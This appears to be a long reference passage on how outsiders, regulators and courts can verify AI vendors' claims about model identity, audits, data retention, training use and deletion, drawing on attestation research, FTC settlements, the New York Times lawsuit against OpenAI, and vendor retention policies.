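Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed this for a model provider and an auditor who don't trust each other. The provider wants to keep the model's weights secret, and the auditor wants to keep the test questions secret so that nobody can train on them. A regulator can agree the test with the auditor beforehand. There are three steps:

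1. Prepare. If the model is too big for the protected machine, the provider can compress it inside a TEE. The hardware signs a statement linking the hash of the original model to the hash of the compressed one.
2. Audit. Both parties verify the machine's attestation, then send it the encrypted model and the encrypted test. The machine runs the test and signs a statement with the score and the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. This statement goes into a transparency log.
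3. Use. A user's prompt goes to another protected machine, which loads the model and stops if its hash differs from the audited one.

The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's TEE with a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The prototype worked but was slow, producing 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU.

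The paper's conclusion gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU. That ratio is actually for an ordinary processor *without* the protection. The paper's own prices per 100,000 tokens, $5.80 in the TEE and $0.12 on the GPU, give

5.80 ÷ 0.12 ≈ 48

The researchers expect the overhead to fall to about five times with GPUs that support TEEs.

A weakness of the "prepare" step is that it lets a provider audit the compressed model and then offer customers the full one, on the grounds that the compressed model approximates it well. In the prototype, the compressed model answered 51.4% of a set of exam questions correctly and the full model 58.9%, partly because the two runs used different settings. A signed link between two models shows that one came from the other, but it doesn't show that they behave alike. Customers should ask for the score of the exact version they will use.

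Everyone involved also has to trust the maker of the protected hardware, which in the prototype is Amazon. The parties could repeat the audit on several makers' hardware so that a reader can choose which maker's signature to trust. But each extra machine would also hold the secret weights and questions, so a flaw in any machine could leak both.

### Confirming that the audited model gave the answer

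In this design, every answer comes with its own signed record. The user's software compares it with the audit's entry in the public log. With invented, shortened hashes, the two could look like this:

```
audit record:    model 7c1e   test b40d     score 51.4%
answer record:   model 7c1e   prompt 93aa   answer e25f   score 51.4%
```

The software should accept the answer only if all of these checks pass:

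1. Both signatures lead back to the hardware maker, and both machines ran approved software.
2. The model hash and the score are the same in both records.
3. The hash of the prompt that the user sent is 93aa, and the hash of the answer that arrived is e25f.

The second check fails if the vendor has swapped the model, and the third fails if the vendor attaches a genuine record from somebody else's conversation. A vendor that answers from an ordinary server can't produce a valid record. A real product would also need to stop vendors from reusing old records for the same prompt, a detail the paper leaves out.

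Checking a hash of the model's weights is stricter than the check that caught NEAR AI's unannounced model swap in May 2026, which compared only model names. A vendor can change the weights without changing the name, but the hash will change. Users of ChatGPT and Claude can't run either check, since as of September 2026 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had documented running its models in trusted execution environments (TEEs).

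### Double-blind evaluation of a Google model

In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tried a similar idea on a commercial model whose weights are secret. Google DeepMind supplied the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, a non-profit institute for AI evaluation, brought unpublished questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. The questions covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI safety institute ran its own set of questions.

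After the two sides agree to work together, one of them rents a protected machine, which it can switch off but not otherwise control. Each side then checks the machine's attestation. They can exchange mock versions of the model and the test to make sure the real ones will be compatible. They then upload the real versions and review each other's code. Once both sides approve, the machine runs the test and releases the result to the agreed recipients.

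The code review is awkward because either side's code may contain trade secrets. The proposed solution lets each side black out parts of its code. A program then confirms that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the machine.

Using a current commercial model was a big step up from an earlier trial in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute, which used the old open model GPT-2 and five rows of data. The researchers put the computing overhead below 5%, but they cited NVIDIA's figure for its hardware and did not measure it themselves. Legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. The paper gives no benchmark scores, so the pilot is evidence that the procedure can work but not that the model is safe.

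The pilot still required trust, mostly in Google. The researchers state that the protection holds unless the cloud provider and the hardware maker collude. Here the cloud provider was Google, the company AVERI wanted to keep its questions from. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report, and outsiders couldn't reproduce the operating system builds. The approved-list check covered only part of Google's code because removing the proprietary parts would have taken too much engineering, and AVERI knowingly accepted this.

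The set-up is still much better than sending the questions through Google's ordinary API, where they would arrive in readable form and could accidentally end up in training data. It offers less protection if Google deliberately tries to get them. Customers also can't learn anything from it about the model they use, because the procedure doesn't link the tested weights to those used in the public service.

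### Proving a property of secret code

If a vendor won't publish its program, attestation gives customers a hash but no idea what the software does. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, proposes to fill this gap with two certificates, both issued by protected machines whose own software anyone can inspect. One machine builds the program from the secret source code. The other runs automated checks on the same source code. The customer sees only hashes and verdicts:

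```
build certificate:   source 4f2a  →  program 9d07
audit certificate:   source 4f2a  →  "no high-severity findings"
running server:                      program 9d07
```

The vendor obtains both certificates, installs the program and sends the certificates to the customer's verifier. The verifier checks the running server's attestation, the build certificate and the audit certificate, then confirms that their hashes match. The two certificates must also name the same build settings. If the vendor had the checks run on clean code but built the program from different code, the source hashes would differ. The build doesn't need to be reproducible, because hardware attestation verifies the link between source and program.

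Such a certificate could support a data retention promise better than most SOC 2 reports can. Imamura's list of possible checks includes taint analysis, which traces where data could travel within a program. A finding that no prompt can reach the disk or an outside server would directly support the claim "we don't store prompts", but only for the audited program and only if the analysis catches every route.

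The prototype does much less than that. It checks the syntax of a single Python script, runs a free security scanner called Bandit on it and produces a signed certificate of the result. It doesn't include the build certificate or the customer's side of the verification.

Vendors could also misuse the system by choosing which certificates to show. A vendor whose model passes an erratic test one time in ten has an 88% chance of passing at least once in 20 tries:

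1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

A vendor could repeat an audit until it passes and then present only the successful certificate, and every signature on it would be valid. Imamura says customers should specify the checks they require instead of accepting whatever the vendor offers. That stops a vendor from picking an easy test, but not from repeating a required one, so customers would also need a public record of every attempt.

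The certificates are also trustworthy only if the machine that signs them is secure. The TEE.fail attack needs equipment that costs under $1,000, so a vendor that hosted its own auditing machine could forge a passing result. Imamura therefore recommends that a neutral company host the machines, and suggests cloud providers because their data centres are hard for either side to enter. Customers of a cloud provider that sells its own AI models would have to find a different host.

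## What regulators and courts can establish about retention, training and deletion

A regulator or a court can order a vendor to hand over records it would rather keep private, which an auditor hired by the vendor cannot do. This power matters most for checking promises about what happens to data after it reaches the server.

### Why outsiders can seldom test these promises

When a user uploads a file, the vendor's main database holds a copy, and so may backups, error logs, search indexes, a subcontractor's servers and an engineer's debugging folder. A training set may hold a cleaned-up version without the user's name. The user can't see any of these copies. Pressing "delete" removes the chat from their screen whether or not the other copies remain.

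Training is a partial exception, because it can affect the model's answers. A membership inference test tries to work out whether a particular text was in the training set, usually by checking whether the model finds it more predictable than similar texts. This is weak evidence about a single record. Suppose, in an invented example, that a test flags 30% of the chats a vendor trained on and 5% of the others, and that the vendor trained on 100 of a company's 1,000 chats. The test flags 30 of those 100 and 45 of the other 900, so the chance that a flagged chat was in the training set is

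30 / (30 + 45) = 40%

The 5% is also hard to establish, since the tester needs comparable texts that certainly weren't in the training set.

A tester can check a vendor's promise not to train on a chat by planting a canary, a made-up sentence containing a random number. The tester picks six digits at random and writes "the quillfern locker code is 483920" in the chat. When the vendor releases a later model, the tester uses a different account to ask it for ten different guesses at the code. If the model was not trained on the chat, the chance that one of the guesses is right is 1 in 100,000. The tester needs a different account because many chatbots can look up a user's earlier chats, so a correct guess from the same account could show storage rather than training.

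As with any canary, wrong answers would be only weak evidence that the developer had not trained on the data, because developers often filter their training data and models seldom memorise a sentence they have seen once.

### The powers that reach the records

In the United States, most cases about broken privacy promises rely on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead. It can demand documents, written answers and sworn testimony before it decides whether to bring a case. It generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, but it can seek penalties when a company breaks an existing order or a more specific rule, such as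 the one protecting children's data.

State attorneys general enforce similar laws. The New York Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* in an unrelated data breach case lists three that the office used, including the state's ban on deceptive business practices. *Summary of 2025 State AG Privacy Enforcement Actions* (Engrav and Haberman, 2025) describes cases from six states, including California's $530,000 settlement with the streaming service Sling TV over how customers opt out of the sale of their data.

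European data protection authorities have the most direct powers. Under the GDPR, they can order a company to provide any information they need, obtain access to the personal data it holds, and inspect its premises and equipment. They can also order deletion, ban a use of data, and fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An authority could therefore order a company to search every database and backup for records linked to one account, which a user can't do. In cross-border cases, the authority in the country where the company has its main EU office usually leads, so a complaint made in Spain may have to wait for the Irish authority to handle it.

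In US lawsuits, each side can demand documents from the other and question its staff under oath. This process, called discovery, can produce detailed evidence about a company's systems, but only on facts relevant to the lawsuit. Courts often keep the results confidential.

### Laws on false statements by AI developers

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, forbids developers of the models trained with the most computing power to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or how the developers manage it. The largest developers also may not misstate whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, though the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. New York's RAISE Act contains a similar ban and is due to take effect in January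 2027.

These laws do little to enforce the vendor promises covered in this reference. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A vendor's false claim that it doesn't keep prompts falls far below that threshold, so customers still depend on general consumer and privacy law.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models and fine them for misleading answers. The Act also requires them to publish a summary of their training data, but the summary describes sources in broad terms, so it wouldn't show whether a particular customer's file was included.

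### Four settled cases

Four cases against consumer technology companies show the results of using these powers. All four were settled, so no court ruled on whether the allegations were true.

**Zoom (2020).** Since at least June 2016, Zoom had told users that they could secure video meetings with end-to-end encryption, which lets only the participants decrypt them. The Federal Trade Commission's *Zoom Video Communications, Inc.; Analysis to Aid Public Comment* (2020) alleges that Zoom's servers held keys that could have let the company access meetings. Zoom also used 128-bit encryption keys instead of the 256-bit ones it advertised. This mattered less, because a company that holds the key can decrypt meetings directly, while nobody can break a 128-bit key by trying every possibility.

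Zoom's third claim was that it stored recordings encrypted once a meeting had ended, but the Federal Trade Commission alleged that some stayed unencrypted on its servers for up to 60 days. The settlement bans false privacy and security claims for 20 years and requires an outside assessment every two years by an assessor subject to FTC approval. Commissioner Rohit Chopra dissented, objecting that the deal offered "no help for affected parties" and that Zoom paid nothing. The majority replied that a court was unlikely to grant more and that seeking more would take years of litigation.

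**Everalbum (2021).** Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever and promised to delete users' photos and videos if they deactivated their accounts. According to the Federal Trade Commission, it hadn't done so for any user until at least October 2019. It had also told users that it would apply facial recognition only if they turned it on, but for most users it was on by default and they couldn't turn it off. Everalbum combined millions of faces from users' photos with public datasets to develop its facial recognition technology.

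The settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos, the numerical descriptions it had made of people's faces without consent, and any facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. The requirement to delete models matters most for AI, because deleting the training data doesn't change a model already trained on it.

**Amazon's Alexa (2023).** Amazon told users of its voice assistant that they could delete their voice recordings and location data. The Federal Trade Commission alleges that when they did, Amazon deleted the data in some places but kept it in others, including written transcripts of deleted recordings in a form it could use for product development. The FTC also alleges that 30,000 employees, many with no business need, had access to voice recordings for at least a year.

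Amazon discovered its problem with deleting location data in early 2018, first acted on it in September 2019 and had it fully under control only in early 2022. A company that is trying to delete data can still fail for years, which is a good reason to ask for more than a promise. Amazon denied breaking the law but paid a $25 million penalty. It faced a penalty, unlike Zoom, because its case also involved the rule on children's data. The penalty came to about $31 for each of the more than 800,000 children who had their own Alexa profiles. The Federal Trade Commission also obtained a ban on creating or improving products with data that customers had asked Amazon to delete, and the Department of Justice announced that a federal court had entered the order.

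**eufy (2025).** eufy sells home security cameras. The *Desai v Anker Technology complaint* (2023), a proposed class action against the company behind the brand, alleges that eufy advertised "local only" storage with no cloud but uploaded small preview images and facial recognition data. The dispute began in November 2022, when a security researcher published tests of the cameras. Security Systems News' *Eufy responds to allegations of insecure cameras, violation of privacy laws* reports that if users chose notifications with pictures, the app sent preview images to the cloud without telling them.

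eufy replied that all video and facial recognition data stayed on the user's device. It said the previews were encrypted, sat only briefly on an Amazon server and were set to delete automatically. That defends the claim about video, but a preview image is still a picture of somebody's home, and "no cloud storage" doesn't mean "brief cloud storage".

In January 2025, New York's attorney general announced a $450,000 settlement with three distributors of home security cameras. The press release *Attorney General James Secures $450,000 from Companies Selling Home Security Cameras*, reprinted by Dissent (2025), reports that investigators found some video travelled without end-to-end encryption. They also found that anyone with the right link could watch a live stream without logging in, and that it might have been possible to guess the link. The distributors must now regularly show that the cameras'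 developer runs security tests and encrypts video. The published findings don't address the claim that storage was "local only", so the settlement doesn't prove that claim false.

Outsiders could have discovered some of these facts without legal powers, but not the ones about storage:

| Case | What a skilled outsider could find | What only internal records could show |
|---|---|---|
| Zoom | The length of the encryption keys | Recordings left unencrypted for up to 60 days |
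| Everalbum | Facial recognition that was on by default | Photos kept after users closed their accounts, and the faces used to develop models |
| Alexa | Little beyond the delete button | Leftover transcripts, staff access and the years of failed fixes |
| eufy | Uploaded previews and streams that opened without a login | Missing procedures for testing security |

The eufy case also shows that an outsider's test can lead to an official investigation. Hunton's *NY Attorney General Secures $450,000 Settlement* confirms that the researcher's disclosure prompted the inquiry, which took a little over two years to produce a settlement.

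### Two regulators' cases against AI companies

In April 2025, the FTC announced a settlement with Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado had advertised 98% accuracy and said it had developed the tool using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. According to the FTC, the model was suited only to academic writing, and independent testing found it was right 53% of the time on general text. The order requires Workado to have evidence for such claims in future and to notify customers. Outsiders could measure the tool's accuracy but couldn't have confirmed what was in its training data.

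The following month, Italy's data protection authority announced a €5 million fine for Luka, the US maker of the companion chatbot Replika. Luka had said it excluded minors, but the authority found that the company had no way of checking users' ages. It also found that Luka had not properly established a legal basis for using people's data. The authority then opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trains its model, and asked what data the company uses and whether it anonymises them.

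In both cases, regulators applied existing law to AI products. Neither case tested a promise to delete chats. The most detailed public record on such promises comes from a copyright lawsuit.

### The court order that stopped OpenAI from deleting chats

*The New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI for training its models on their articles. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all ChatGPT output that it would otherwise delete. The publishers wanted to search it for evidence. OpenAI asked District Judge Sidney Stein to overturn the order, but he refused in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Stein reasoned that one could infer some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

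OpenAI had promised to remove deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. In *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), OpenAI called the court order to preserve chats an overreach that conflicted with its commitments to users, and said it had to comply while it appealed. It stored the preserved chats separately, and only a small legal and security team could access them. The order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team and ordinary API customers, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu.

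Customers with zero data retention were unaffected by the court's preservation order because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve. This is an advantage of not storing data over promising to delete it later, since a court can suspend a deletion schedule.

OpenAI's promise to delete chats within 30 days had always included an exception for legal duties, so OpenAI didn't deceive anyone here. But someone who deleted a chat in June 2025 and checked only the "30 days" would have wrongly believed the chat was gone by August.

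The duty ended on 26 September 2025 by agreement between the two sides. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) contains three qualifications:

- OpenAI keeps the chats it had already preserved.
- It no longer has to keep those that came from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.
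- It must go on preserving new output from accounts linked to nearly 90 listed web domains, wherever the users are.

OpenAI told its users about the first two, but its update of 22 October doesn't mention the third. So its statement that it no longer has to keep new user data indefinitely is true for nearly everyone, but not for people with accounts at those domains.

The publishers also wanted to read users' chats. OpenAI proposed to search for relevant ones itself instead of handing over a large sample, but Stein upheld orders to produce the full sample of 20 million chats, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says that the company first removed or masked personal details and that it limits what the publishers' side can copy or print. It adds that the publishers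 and Wang cited Anthropic's willingness to produce five million users' conversations in a case of its own. In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). A vendor's promise that nobody outside the company will read a user's chats therefore needs the same exception for legal duties as its promise to delete them.

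### Can OpenAI search its own training data?

In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for hiding evidence. Their motion (News Plaintiffs, 2026) accuses OpenAI of misrepresenting its ability to search its training data and of making billions of chats unsearchable by deleting or compressing them.

The main evidence comes from Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI witness who had given five sworn declarations in the case. Wang found the witness unprepared for the first round of questioning and ordered a second. According to the motion, as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026), OpenAI had said for two years that it couldn't search its training data and chat logs for the publishers' articles, and only the second session revealed that it could.

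OpenAI calls the accusations "blatantly false" and describes the motion as another attempt to invade users' privacy, according to *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026). The publishers are asking for their legal fees, among other penalties. The court does not seem to have ruled on the motion so far, so the accusations have some evidence behind them but no court finding.

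Whether a developer can search its training data matters beyond copyright cases. If it can search for a newspaper article, it can also search for a canary, a unique string that a customer planted in its own data. A regulator could then check a "not used for training" promise by ordering that search, instead of relying on what the model happens to reproduce. If the developer can't search its training data, it's fair to ask how it knows that a customer's data isn't there.

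### What "zero" data retention leaves out

OpenAI's June 2025 post says that under zero data retention (ZDR), prompts and answers are "never logged". OpenAI's developer documentation is more careful. Even for a customer with ZDR, some data stays for a while:

| Data | What OpenAI keeps |
|---|---|
| Answers to requests that run in the background | On disk for about ten minutes |
| Audio answers | One hour |
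| Cached intermediate calculations for a prompt | Encrypted, for up to 24 hours |
| Uploaded files, batch jobs and jobs that customise a model | Not covered by ZDR, and kept until deleted |
| Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse | Kept for manual review |
| Data the model sends to an outside tool | Depends on the tool's operator |

Most of these exceptions are reasonable. OpenAI has to store a background answer for the customer to collect it, and US law requires companies to report apparent child abuse images. But a customer who tells a hospital that OpenAI "stores nothing" is promising more than OpenAI does.

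OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw ZDR for a particular customer and model after written notice. It may then keep the content in encrypted logs that staff can't review unless the law requires it. If it is investigating or preventing severe risks, it may instead keep and read content its automated systems have flagged. OpenAI may never have used this right, but an auditor should ask for any such notices.

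### Anthropic's 30-day rule

From 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention (ZDR) on its strongest models. Organisations with a ZDR agreement could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 only if they let Anthropic keep their prompts and answers for 30 days. Axios noted that several business customers had ZDR agreements. The terms did not change for older models, consumers or organisations without ZDR.

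Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives safety as the reason for storing conversations. Some attacks can't be detected from a single request, such as sending hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one works. Spying campaigns may also be detectable only when automated systems compare many requests. Anthropic says that staff can't read stored conversations by default, only a small group can review flagged ones, and a tamper-proof log records every access. Customers can't verify most of this themselves, though eligible organisations can add their own encryption keys and receive access logs.

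The explanation is plausible, and Anthropic announced the change openly. It also applied to new models, so nobody's existing prompts became subject to storage. But customers had bought ZDR partly to avoid having to judge whether a vendor's reasons for keeping data were good. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Microsoft restricted internal use of the models and that regulated companies found them hard to adopt.

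OpenAI took the opposite position in August. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for misuse across related requests while the customer keeps the data. OpenAI says that when the system detects a risk, staff see only the type of activity and how serious it is, unless the customer chooses to share the text.

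In September, Anthropic announced a similar design in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Under this design, monitoring data can be stored in the customer's own cloud account, and the customer's own staff review any alerts. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention (ZDR).

Anthropic's *Covered Models* page, updated in November for the 5.2 versions, still makes 30-day retention the default, so Willing's headline that Anthropic dropped the requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1 goes too far. The zero data retention (ZDR) option covers only the Fable models and mainly customers' internal applications, and Anthropic can change or withdraw it. The page gives the retention period as "at least" 30 days, while the June policy gives a flat 30 days with exceptions, so a contract should state which applies.

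A company that controls the storage can check part of the promise. It can see what is in its own cloud account, read the access log and delete files itself, but it would need attestation or an auditor to confirm that the vendor keeps no second copy.

Vendors can also change their promises to ordinary users. Anthropic (2025) gave people with consumer accounts until 8 October of that year to decide whether to let it train on their new and resumed chats. If they agree, Anthropic may keep a version without identifying details for up to five years. If they don't, it removes deleted chats from its storage systems within 30 days. A user's rights over a deleted chat therefore depend on their training setting.

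### What would prove that xAI deleted the Grok Build uploads?

After cereblab's traffic captures showed Grok Build uploading whole code repositories, Elon Musk promised that SpaceXAI would delete everything users had uploaded. "Zero anything whatsoever will remain," he wrote, according to Axios. The company later acknowledged that it had retained coding data from some users during the early test phase and said it was deleting that data, according to CyberInsider's *SpaceXAI admits Grok retained developer data in open source announcement*.

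Nobody can prove from outside that a file no longer exists. A company can, however, produce evidence that would be difficult to fake and risky to lie about. For Grok Build, a convincing set would include these:

1. **A list of where the data went.** It should cover the storage bucket, backups, logs, debugging copies, search indexes, training sets and any other company that received data. Amazon's failure with Alexa was mostly a failure at this step.

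2. **An inventory made before deletion.** The company records a hash, date and account number for each upload, without the contents. Otherwise nobody can tell later whether it deleted all the uploads or only the ones it remembered.

3. **Records from the storage provider.** The uploads went to Google's cloud, whose logs can show deletion commands that SpaceXAI didn't write itself. An auditor also needs to check the recovery settings, because cloud storage can keep deleted files or old versions for a time.

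4. **An independent search.** An outside auditor looks for the inventory's hashes in every place on the list. cereblab's canaries would be useful here, since the auditor knows the exact text and knows that SpaceXAI's server accepted the upload. The auditor should first plant a fresh marker and find it, to show that the search works.

5. **An account of training.** The company should state whether any uploaded code entered a training set and which models used it. If some did, deleting the repositories isn't enough, as the Everalbum settlement recognised.

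6. **A signature with consequences.** A sworn statement to a regulator is worth more than a post on X, because a false one can lead to prosecution. FTC settlements that require deletion usually ask for one.

If the auditor searches for a random 300 of 20,000 uploaded repositories and finds none, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 1%, so around 200 could remain. A computer can easily search for all 20,000 hashes, so there's no good reason to check only a sample. But a hash search finds only exact copies, so finding a repository that somebody unpacked or edited would require searching for pieces of its text.

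If a vendor encrypts each user's data with a separate key, it can destroy that key to make every encrypted copy unreadable, including those in old backups, without having to find each one. This method, called cryptographic erasure, works only if nobody copied the key or saved the data unencrypted. xAI hasn't said whether it stored the uploads this way.

If Musk keeps his promise and nothing remains, investigators can no longer establish how many people the uploads affected, whether they contained passwords, or who opened them. A company that expects a lawsuit may also have a legal duty to keep such records. The better course is to preserve the inventory and access logs, give an independent party time to examine them, and then delete the uploads.

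None of this evidence seems to have appeared. In July, The Next Web noted that no independent audit had confirmed the deletion, and Axios listed as an open question how customers could verify it. SpaceXAI may well have deleted everything, but its users have only the company's statement to rely on.
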